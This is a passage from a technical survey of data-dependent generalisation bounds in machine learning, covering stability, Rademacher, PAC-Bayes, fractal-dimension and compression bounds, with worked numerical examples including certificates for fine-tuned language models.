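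With this many inputs, some combination of $k$ of them approximates $w$ closely enough to classify the whole sample correctly. One factor $(2\mathrm{e}m/k)^k$ counts the choices of inputs, and the other counts the labellings by linear classifiers in the $k$-dimensional space they span.

If all inputs have length 1 and the boundary passes through the origin, the sum of the $|\alpha_j|$ is $1/\Gamma$. For a margin of 0.1, the condition becomes $k \ge 10{,}000\,r_k^2$. If the inputs form 25 clusters of radius 0.05, then $k$ is at most 25 and the bound is 0.11. Ten clusters of radius 0.03 give a bound of 0.053. Without clustering, $k$ is too large for the bound to be useful, and the bound becomes vacuous once $k$ exceeds about 340. The perceptron argument gave 0.057 for the same margin without assuming clusters, so the new bound is smaller only on tightly clustered data.

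A single training run is enough to compute this bound. The run gives the margin and the coefficients, and any grouping of the inputs into $k$ balls gives an upper limit on $r_k$.

### Sets that depend on the sample

A bound can also cover the gap at every parameter vector that a training run visits, instead of only the final one. Let $W(S)$ contain the parameter vectors after each step of a run on $S$. Each parameter vector $w$ has a loss between 0 and 1 on each example, and $L(w)$ and $\hat L_S(w)$ now denote its expected loss on a fresh example and its average loss on the sample. A bound on the largest gap in $W(S)$ allows the user to stop training at any step, even one chosen by looking at the data. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* that the usual bounds for the last step do not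 allow this.

The standard Rademacher bound does not apply to $W(S)$. Its proof swaps examples between the sample and a ghost sample, which is valid only if the class stays the same, but a swap changes the training run and therefore $W(S)$. With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the formula would give a penalty of only 0.041 for the memoriser from the luckiness section, whose gap is 0.5 on coin-flip labels.

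### Stability of the set

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, require the set to change little when one example changes. A family of sets $H(S)$ is $\beta$-stable if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, every $h$ in $H(S)$ has a counterpart $h'$ in $H(S')$ whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ on every possible example. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H(S)$ then satisfies

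$$L(h) \;\le\; \hat L_S(h) + 2R^{\diamond} + (1 + 2\beta m)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The definition of $R^{\diamond}$ uses two samples, $S$ and $T$, and a random sign for each position. A mixed sample takes its example from $T$ wherever the sign is $-1$ and from $S$ everywhere else. $R^{\diamond}$ is the expected value of the largest correlation between the signs and a hypothesis's losses on $T$, over all hypotheses in the set built from the mixed sample.

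The factor $1 + 2\beta m$ comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Changing one example changes the training average by at most $1/m$, and moving to the counterpart hypothesis changes the true and training losses by at most $\beta$ each. With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the last term is 0.012 for a fixed set, 0.037 for $\beta = 1/m$ and 0.26 for $\beta = 10/m$. For the memoriser, $\beta = 1$, so the bound is vacuous.

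A common case is a preprocessing step that uses the training data. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and the learner subtracts the training mean before fitting a linear function with $\|w\| \le 1$. Changing one example moves the mean by at most $2/m$. If the loss changes no faster than the prediction, $\beta$ is at most $2/m$ and the last term is 0.061. The complexity $R^{\diamond}$ is at most $2/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.02, so the total penalty is at most 0.10. If the user had fixed the centre in advance, the penalty would be at most 0.052. Only the set of functions has to be stable, so the learner may choose $w$ by any method, even an unstable one.

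Foster and colleagues treat distillation similarly. A stable algorithm first trains a complex model, and the learner then picks any simpler model close to it. They also cover bagging, which averages models trained on random subsamples. If the subsample size grows more slowly than $\sqrt{m}$ and there are enough subsamples, the gap tends to zero even if the underlying algorithm is unstable.

The value of $\beta$ is a worst case over all pairs of neighbouring samples, so establishing it requires a proof about the algorithm, and no single run is enough. Evaluating $R^{\diamond}$ directly would require rebuilding the set for many mixed samples, so in practice one also needs a theoretical upper bound on it, as in the centring example.

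### Retraining on mixed samples

In *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023) bound the expected gap without assuming stability. They take two samples of $m$ examples each and form all $2^m$ mixtures whose $i$-th example is the $i$-th example of one sample or the other. Training $A$ on every mixture gives a finite set $\hat\Theta$ of models. The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of these models' losses on one of the two original samples. The expected gap of the trained model is at most twice the expected value of this complexity.

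This bound is exact for the memoriser with coin-flip labels. About half of the examples are negative, and the memoriser classifies each of those correctly exactly when the mixture includes it. So for any pattern of signs on the negative examples, some mixture matches it. The complexity is 0.25 on average, and the bound is twice that, 0.5, which equals the true gap.

A version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ replaces the expected complexity with its largest possible value, $R_{\max}$:

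$$L(A(S)) \;\le\; \hat L_S(A(S)) + 4R_{\max} + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Sachs and colleagues apply it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters using one randomly chosen example. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), each step of suitable size multiplies the distance between any two parameter vectors by at most $\gamma < 1$. Two runs that use the same examples in their last $k$ steps therefore end close together. Each of those steps has at most two possible examples, so $2^k$ models are enough to approximate all $2^m$ outputs.

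If there are 10,000 examples, the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1 and the loss changes at most as fast as the parameters, then $\gamma = 0.9$ requires $k = 94$. The gap is then at most 0.38 at 95% confidence, for any number of parameters. The bound falls to 0.18 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and is vacuous for $\gamma = 0.99$. The argument does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not strongly convex in their parameters.

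Measuring the complexity directly would take up to $2^{10{,}000}$ training runs and a second sample. The SGD bound avoids this because it needs only constants of the loss and the step size.

### A master theorem for random sets

Dupuis and colleagues instead use a penalty that grows with how much information the set contains about the sample. Their approach extends PAC-Bayesian theory, which compares a learner's random output with a distribution fixed before the data arrive. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) presents this approach as the foundation for most of the recent bounds on training trajectories.

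Let $P$ be a distribution over sets of models, chosen without using the sample. Let $Q_S$ be the distribution of the set $W$ that the algorithm produces from $S$, and let $\Phi(W,S)$ be any function of the set and the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the algorithm's randomness,

$$\Phi(W,S) \;\le\; \ln\frac{dQ_S}{dP}(W) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln \mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{W \sim P}\big[\mathrm{e}^{\Phi(W,S)}\big].$$

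The first term on the right, $I$, compares how likely the set $W$ is under $Q_S$ and under $P$. The theorem assumes that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q_S$, that $\Phi$ is measurable and that the expectations exist. The proof applies Markov's inequality once to $\mathrm{e}^{\Phi(W,S) - I}$, whose expected value is at most the double expectation on the right.

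That double expectation is easy to bound because, under $P$, the set is independent of the sample and the usual Rademacher argument works. Let $\hat R_S(W)$ be the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Taking $\Phi$ to be $\lambda$ times the largest gap in $W$ minus $2\lambda \hat R_S(W)$ gives

$$\max_{w \in W}\big[L(w) - \hat L_S(w)\big] \;\le\; 2\hat R_S(W) + \frac{I + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{9\lambda}{8m}$$

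for independent examples and any $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance. Increasing $\lambda$ reduces the charge for information but raises the last term. At the best $\lambda$, the two terms add up to $3\sqrt{(I + \ln(1/\delta))/(2m)}$. With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, this is 0.037 for $I = 0$, 0.22 for $I = 100$ and 0.67 for $I = 1{,}000$. It exceeds 1 when $I$ is above about 2,200, which is roughly a third of a bit per example.

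The complexity term is often a smaller problem than $I$. A run of one million steps visits at most one million parameter vectors, and Massart's lemma limits $2\hat R_S(W)$ to 0.11. But if training is deterministic, $Q_S$ puts all its probability on one set, and $I$ is finite only if $P$ gives that set positive probability. $P$ can give positive probability to only countably many sets, so $I$ is usually infinite when the output varies continuously with the data. Rounding each parameter to 32 bits makes $I$ finite, but it is still about 22 million for a deterministic algorithm that returns one model with a million parameters, if $P$ is uniform over the possible outputs.

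Adding noise to the training makes $I$ manageable. Dupuis and colleagues study stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise at every step. Let the noise in each parameter at step $k$ have variance $\sigma^2\eta_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the step size, and let $g_k$ be the gradient. Their bound on the average, over the noise, of the largest gap is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_k \eta_k\,\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2}.$$

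This comes from letting $P$ describe the same noisy process without gradients, which makes the average of $I$ at most $\sum_k \eta_k\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. For 1,000 steps of size 0.01, gradients of length 1 and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this is 50, and the total penalty with 10,000 examples is 0.23. However, with a million parameters, the noise at each step has a length of about 32, while the gradient moves the parameters by only 0.01. Reducing the noise would make training more practical but would also worsen the bound.

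The user can estimate the squared gradients by repeating the noisy training on the same sample. But Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound on the information term is known for SGD without added noise or for Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. Many earlier bounds use the mutual information between the sample and the output. Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023) note in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* that this quantity depends on the joint distribution of data and trained models, so it cannot be computed from one training set.

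### Covering numbers and fractal dimension

Two special cases of the theorem replace $\hat R_S(W)$ with a geometric measure of the set. Suppose the loss changes by at most $c$ times the distance between parameter vectors, and let $N_r(W)$ be the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover $W$. For bounded sets with measurable covering numbers, $2\hat R_S(W)$ is at most

$$2cr + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_r(W)}{m}}.$$

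The 0–1 loss does not meet this condition, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip a prediction.

The second case concerns how the covering number grows at small scales. If $N_r(W)$ grows roughly like $r^{-D}$ as $r$ shrinks, $D$ is the set's Minkowski dimension, which need not be a whole number. Taking $r$ of order $1/m$ turns the main term into about $2\sqrt{2D\ln(m)/m}$. With 10,000 examples, this term is about 0.27 if $D = 10$, and about 86 if the set fills a space of one million parameters. The survey's version of the bound measures distance by the difference in losses on the training sample. It holds only for large enough $m$ and assumes that the covering numbers approach their limiting growth rate uniformly over sample sizes. The information term remains in both cases.

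A real training run has finitely many steps, so the set of points it visits has Minkowski dimension 0. Sachs and colleagues therefore use a version of the dimension defined for finite sets. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2024) connects the visited points by the shortest tree and adds up the lengths of its edges, each raised to a power $\alpha$. A run that stays in tight clusters has a small sum. The user can compute the tree from one run, but the sum enters the bound only through a logarithm. If one million steps have a total length of 10, $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the geometric terms add up to 0.10 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.11 from simply counting the steps.

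These bounds also contain the total mutual information between the sample and the trajectory, which cannot be determined from the training run. The main results of *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) contain this term too.

### Trading complexity against stability

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, remove the information term by returning to stability. Their condition compares runs on two samples with the same random choices, such as the order of the examples. If the samples differ in $J$ examples, any point chosen from one trajectory must have a counterpart on the other whose loss differs by at most $J\beta$ on average. For any $J$ that divides $m$,

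$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{w \in W(S)}\big(L(w) - \hat L_S(w)\big)\Big] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{T}(W(S))\big] + 2J\beta,$$

where $T$ is a set of $J$ fresh examples. Replacing $J$ training examples makes the trajectory independent of the ones removed, so the ordinary Rademacher argument applies to those $J$ examples. A larger $J$ reduces the complexity term but increases the charge for changing the trajectory.

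Suppose SGD takes 1,000 steps of size 0.0005 on a smooth convex loss with 10,000 examples, and the loss changes by at most the distance the parameters move. If one example is replaced, the runs with the old and new examples move apart by at most 0.001 each time SGD draws that example, and the other steps do not increase the distance. SGD draws a given example 0.1 times on average, so the expected change in loss, $\beta$, is at most 0.0001. The table uses Massart's lemma for the 1,000 visited points.

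| Examples replaced, $J$ | Complexity term | Stability term | Bound on the expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 625 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 2.07 (vacuous) |

If $\beta$ falls like $1/m$, the best choice of $J$ gives a bound that falls like $m^{-1/3}$. Halving this bound takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $m^{-1/2}$.

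The stability constant is hard to keep small in realistic training. Tuci and colleagues give a general lemma that adds up the instability of all the steps, which gives about 0.05 in this example instead of 0.0001. They also cover non-convex losses if the step size shrinks like $1/k$. With the constants for the loss, its smoothness and the size of the parameter region all set to 1, and step sizes of $0.5/k$, their formula gives $\beta \approx 3$ for 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, which is larger than the greatest possible difference in loss.

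One training run provides the trajectory and its geometric complexity for the topological bounds of Tuci and colleagues, but $\beta$ has to come from a proof, although they describe the bounds as fully computable. They also estimate $\beta$ by training on neighbouring data sets, and find that it falls as the sample grows. This estimate supports the theory but does not guarantee the bound, because it covers only the pairs of data sets they tried.

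### The complexity of an optimiser's next step

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, apply Rademacher complexity to the updates an optimiser can make from its current parameters. Let $\xi(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on example $z$ minus the average gradient over the distribution. For a batch of $n$ independent examples $z_i$ and a set $U$ of possible updates, the algorithmically adjusted directional Rademacher complexity is

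$$R^{\mathrm{dir}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{u \in U}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\xi(z_i)\cdot u\right|\right].$$

It is large when the gradients vary a lot along directions in which the optimiser might move. If $|\xi(z)\cdot u|$ never exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the batch gradient differs from the true average gradient, along every update in $U$, by at most

$$e = 2R^{\mathrm{dir}} + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

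Suppose also that the curvature of the expected loss is at most $q$. If the batch gradient is $v$ and the optimiser takes a step of size $\eta$ along $-u$, the expected loss falls by at least $\eta(v \cdot u - e) - \tfrac12\eta^2 q\|u\|^2$. The failure probability increases by the chance that the update lies outside $U$.

This theorem concerns the progress of one step and does not bound the gap between training and true error. The batch must also be fresh, because if the optimiser draws it from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers only the average loss on that set.

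The guarantee is weak even in a simple case. Let the expected loss be $w^2/2$ at $w = 1$, and let each example's gradient be 0 or 2 with equal probability. For SGD with 100 examples and 95% confidence, $e$ is 0.81. If the batch gradient equals its mean of 1, the largest guaranteed decrease in expected loss is 0.018, at a step size of 0.19, where the actual decrease is 0.17.

Rana and colleagues compute the complexity exactly for a three-parameter network trained on a distribution with four possible examples. They compare SGD and Adam in six settings, with 1,024 pairs of runs in each. Late in training, SGD had lower complexity and lower loss in three settings, and Adam did in the other three. The optimiser with the lower average complexity also had the lower average loss at 86.5% to 98.4% of steps, depending on the setting. However, they had used preliminary runs to pick settings in which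 the two rankings agreed, so these figures do not show how often complexity predicts loss in general.

Their larger experiment fine-tunes a small set of parameters added to the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Every ten steps, an adaptive method estimates how much an SGD update and an Adam update would each reduce the loss, subtracts an estimated complexity penalty from each reduction, and picks the update with the higher result. After 100 updates, the loss was 1.087 for the adaptive method, 1.167 for Adam and 1.294 for SGD. Each choice required at least 256 extra evaluations of individual text sequences, compared with ten training sequences between choices. The results have no uncertainty intervals.

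In this experiment, Rana and colleagues estimate the penalty from four candidate updates per optimiser, 32 text sequences and 32 random draws of signs. A single run can produce such an estimate if the extra sequences are available, but it cannot provide the complexity over all possible updates or the constants $M$ and $q$. They therefore call the selection score a heuristic and claim no guarantee for the trained model.

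## What data-dependent bounds can certify for neural networks

The score for choosing between SGD and Adam updates was useful in one experiment, although it came with no guarantee. A bound can also hold without helping anyone choose a model. It therefore helps to check three properties separately. A bound is valid if it holds with the stated probability. It is non-vacuous if it is below 1 or, by a stricter standard, below the error of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes. It tracks generalisation if, of two models, the one with the lower true error also has the lower bound.

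### Valid, small and informative

Suppose a learner chooses from a million rules listed in advance, using 10,000 examples. With 95% confidence, every rule that makes no training mistakes has a true error of at most 0.0017. This bound is valid and small, but it is the same for a perfect rule as for one with a true error of 0.001. Burges's shortcut for support vector machines gave an invalid bound that was far too large, but it still indicated a good kernel width. A small value doesn't show that a bound is valid either, since the single-hypothesis formula gave 0.014 for the memoriser, whose true error is 0.5.

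A valid bound can even grow with the sample size while the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the sample size $m$ grew, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$. Two published bounds based on the sizes of the weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their initial values on larger samples. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 3.3 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6.

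These runs updated the weights after each example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. A VC bound based on the number of parameters does fall as $1/\sqrt{m}$, but for a network of this size it is far above 1. Nagarajan and Kolter also want a bound to vary with width and depth as the actual gap does, to grow with the share of random labels, and to apply to the network as trained. No bound they knew of met all these requirements.

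### When uniform convergence fails for the models training returns

Large networks can fit random labels, so a uniform bound over every hypothesis a network can represent is vacuous. The natural remedy is to consider only the hypotheses that training returns. Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest uniform convergence bound this allows. For a fixed distribution and deterministic learning algorithm, they discard a set of samples with total probability at most $\delta$ and keep only the hypotheses that the algorithm returns on the remaining samples. The bound is the largest absolute difference between the true error of any kept hypothesis and its error on any remaining sample, with the discarded set chosen to make this difference as small as possible.

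Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The noise part $z$ has $p$ independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance $32/p$, so its squared length is close to 32. The learner starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which gives

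$$w_{\text{signal}} = 2mu, \qquad w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i z_i.$$

The signal weights add 4 to the margin of every example. On a fresh example, the noise weights add a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $32\sqrt{m/p}$. With 10,000 examples and 10 million noise coordinates, this standard deviation is about 1, so the true error is about 0.00004. On a training example, the margin is about 36, because $w_{\text{noise}}$ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32.

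If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the margins become about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier gets all 10,000 altered examples wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample is exactly as likely as the original.

This makes uniform convergence fail. If the discarded samples have total probability at most 1/4, a random sample and its altered version are both kept with probability at least 1/2. Some kept hypothesis therefore has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on a kept sample. Discarding the altered sample would fix the problem for that hypothesis, but each hypothesis has its own bad sample, and the same collection of samples has to work for all hypotheses.

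The theorem covers every $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\delta \le 1/4$, provided $p$ is at least of order both $m\ln(m/\delta)$ and $m\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual gap is at most $\varepsilon$, while the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The Rademacher margin bound fails here too. Rescaling the weights to length 1 gives a margin of about $6/\sqrt{m}$. The inputs have length about 5.7, so the main term of the penalty is about 1.9 for every sample size.

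Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on $m$ examples, with $m$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly like $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although they had the same distribution as the training sample. This part of the argument rests on experiments because the trained network has no simple formula.

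They conjecture that gradient descent finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small fluctuations around the training points. These fluctuations rarely affect new inputs, but they make the set of possible boundaries very complex.

### Replies to the argument

In the example, the error on the altered sample is far above the true error. A generalisation bound only needs to limit how far the true error exceeds the sample error, and that difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for every kept hypothesis because their true errors are all small. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem would not apply to a one-sided bound, but answer that existing proofs control both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated for one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples too. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) notes that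 one-sided convergence always follows once one knows that the learner succeeds, but it is hard to prove without that knowledge.

The same work proposes considering only predictors with zero training error on the actual sample. This excludes the troublesome pair, because the hypothesis gets every altered example wrong. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) shows that such a restriction can explain why linear regression with Gaussian inputs sometimes predicts well despite fitting noisy data exactly. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) recovers this result and extends the guarantees to predictors that regularisation prevents from fitting the data exactly. These results answer the objection for linear regression but do not provide a bound for an ordinary deep network.

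Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided convergence but apply it to a surrogate, a predictor $Q$ that depends less on the sample than the learned hypothesis $h$ does. The expected gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(h) - \hat L_S(h)] = \mathbb{E}[L(h) - L(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[L(Q) - \hat L_S(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat L_S(Q) - \hat L_S(h)].$$

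Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible surrogates. The main example uses strings of bits, labelled by whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings that are not in the training sample but whose complements are. It makes no training mistakes and has a tiny true error. But a classifier trained on the complements of a sample would normally get every string in the original sample wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before.

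The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training string and averages over all possible ways to fill them in. For 10,000 strings of 100 bits, discarding 20 bits gives a bound of 0.14 on the expected gap, and discarding 25 gives 0.004. In a second example, on linear regression, the surrogate is the predictor that training would have produced from noiseless labels.

Negrea and colleagues point out that a surrogate that discards all information, or none, turns the equation into a tautology. Constructing a good surrogate also requires knowledge of the problem. In the bit-string example, that knowledge already gives the true error, so the method's value there is in showing what uniform convergence can and cannot explain.

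The failure is consistent with the theorem that a class is learnable for all distributions only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem concerns a whole learning problem, whereas the question here concerns one algorithm on one distribution. The failure also does not directly rule out the trajectory bounds of the previous section, which let the set of models depend on the sample and add an information or stability term.

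### Bounds that are tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove limits on all generalisation bounds, including those that do not use uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. When some rule in the class has zero error, a uniformly tight bound exists only if one can accurately estimate the true error from the information the bound is allowed to use.

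Their first theorem concerns bounds that use only the hypothesis class, the sample and the learned hypothesis. If the VC dimension $d$ is large and the sample has at most $d/2$ examples, then for every such estimate there is an algorithm and a distribution for which the probability of coming within about 1/8 of the true error is not much above one half.

Seldin's construction for infinite VC dimension shows why. It uses 20,000 shattered points with coin-flip labels and a sample of 10,000 examples. One learner happens to favour the correct labelling and returns it, so its true error is 0. Another fits the sample and guesses all other labels at random, so its true error is about 0.25 or more. Both learned hypotheses are random labellings that agree with the sample, so the sample and hypothesis can't reveal which learner was used. Any estimate of true error based only on them is therefore wrong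 by about 1/8 or more for at least one learner.

Knowing the algorithm would settle this case, so the second theorem allows the bound to use a complete description of it. Even then, if the class is rich enough, an algorithm that learns well on some distributions cannot have a bound that is tight on all of them.

Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 11. Each input is a list of $p$ numbers from 0 to 10, and the correct rule multiplies each entry by a fixed coefficient and adds the results modulo 11. Two different rules agree on exactly 1/11 of all inputs, so a learned rule has a true error of either 0 or 10/11. Suppose the learner has $m < p$ examples and prefers a family of rules with $m$ free coefficients. On about 90% of samples, exactly one rule in this family fits, whichever rule is correct. The learner returns that rule, whose true error is 0 if the correct rule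 belongs to the family and 10/11 otherwise, even though it fits the sample equally well in both cases.

For every such learner and every estimator of its error, there is a distribution on which the estimate misses the true error by at least 5/11 (about 0.45) with probability above 0.4. Choosing between the two possible values by coin flip would fail half the time. An algorithm that always returns the same rule learns nothing, but its error is easy to estimate.

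Neither theorem makes any bound invalid, and neither shows that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Gastpar and colleagues list several assumptions that a defender could reject:

- They define a setting as overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration. A defender could say that practical problems come from a much narrower set. People do not label photographs by flipping coins.
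- The first theorem covers a bound only if it ignores the algorithm and the distribution. They think that many published norm-based, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds fit this description, but accept that others disagree.
- Uniform tightness may not matter, because a user can compute the bound for one trained model and see whether it is small.

The last objection is strong if the purpose is to certify one model, since a valid bound of 0.1 is just as good even if the same formula gives 0.9 elsewhere. It is weaker as a defence of bounds meant to explain why networks generalise. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for this setting name the distributions on which it is tight, or state what the algorithm cannot learn.

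### Shallow networks near their starting point

Bottou's bound of about 0.28 for LeNet5 covered random splits of one data set. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the loss on new data for networks with one hidden layer. Their Rademacher bound depends on how far training moves the hidden units from their random starting weights. For a network with one output, the main measure is

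$$\kappa = \sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\|,$$

where $w_j$ holds the trained weights of hidden unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ its starting weights, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output. A unit that hardly moves adds little, so extra width need not raise the bound much. Suppose a network has 262,144 hidden units with output weights of 1/512 each, and training moves only one unit, by a distance of 1. Then $\kappa$ is 0.002, whereas earlier bounds use the product of the total distance moved and the length of the output weight vector, which is 1.

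They tested the bound on networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in 13,007 MNIST images, with 64 to 262,144 hidden units, and aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 131,072 units. The largest network had over 200 million parameters. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds they compared it with did.

A bound below 1 is a modest result for a two-class task, where random guessing has an error of 0.5. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, so the experiments do not show whether the bound stays small for networks that fit their data completely. They also varied the width but not the sample size, which leaves open whether the bound would grow with more data, as the older norm-based bounds did for deeper networks. Lei and Xie prove a lower bound on the complexity of their class that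 matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. A much smaller generalisation bound would therefore require a smaller class of networks.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior $P$, a probability distribution over hypotheses that the user fixes before seeing the data. The learner may return any distribution $Q$ over hypotheses and predict with a random draw from it. In a standard version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

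$$L(Q) \;\le\; \hat L_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $L(Q)$ and $\hat L_S(Q)$ are average errors over draws from $Q$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is large if $Q$ favours hypotheses that $P$ makes unlikely. For a single hypothesis $h$ from a countable class, $\ln(1/P(h))$ plays the same role. A compression bound uses a code fixed in advance and gives a hypothesis with a description of $C$ bits a prior probability of about $2^{-C}$. The penalty is then roughly $\sqrt{C\ln 2/(2m)}$, however many parameters the network has.

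The bound is valid for any prior but small only if the prior suits the problem. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this idea to choosing a text prompt for a language model, and notes that an uninformative prior over all prompts can give a vacuous bound when there are few examples. With 100 examples, 95% confidence and a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform prior gives a penalty of 1.05. A prior that encodes the chosen prompt at 4 bits per token lowers the penalty to 0.54.

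Small bounds for deep networks usually apply to a modified version of the network. Nagarajan and Kolter observe that the smallest bounds available in 2019 held only after compressing the network, adding randomness to it or optimising it further. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a small bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

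Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, build the compression into training. They fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, by rewarding answers that a program can check. They first train a large update to the model on the task, then train a much smaller update, with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the first. They round each number to one of five levels and encode the result in 3,426 to 7,987 bits. The description includes 4 bits to specify which of ten rounding schemes they chose after seeing the results. Describing all four billion parameters at 16 bits each would give a penalty above 100 on every task they tried.

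Language models choose words at random, so the same prompt can produce both right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues rewrite each choice as picking the word with the highest score after adding random noise that does not depend on the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the usual argument applies. They estimate accuracy from $m_0 = 4{,}096$ of the training prompts, with $n = 64$ answers to each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true accuracy is no lower than the measured accuracy minus

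$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the formula gives these penalties.

| Task | Training prompts | Description in bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

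The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 percentage points above the measured accuracy of the original model. In a separate calculation for database queries, using the three-level reward from training, Zhu and colleagues report a guaranteed accuracy of 0.56. The measured accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the performance of the larger updates. The bounds were vacuous for a standard update of the smallest size without the special compression.

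These numbers are useful, but they hold only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The original model must also not depend on the training prompts, because the description covers only the change to that model. This is hard to check when the prompts come from public data sets, which the original model may already have been trained on. Zhu and colleagues also have not shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

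Other recent bounds for language models are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by an "effective dimension", the number of active features inside the model. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.37 bits, and random guessing gives 15.62. The bound was 14.84 with a calibration set of 200,000, but with a set of 32,000 it was 20.11, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from random guessing. For Gemma-2B, the measured loss was 6.43, random guessing gives 17.97, and the bound with the larger set was 13.60.

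### Comparison with a held-out test set

A test set gives a smaller bound with a much simpler argument. If a model makes errors on a fraction $\hat e$ of $n$ fresh examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error is at most

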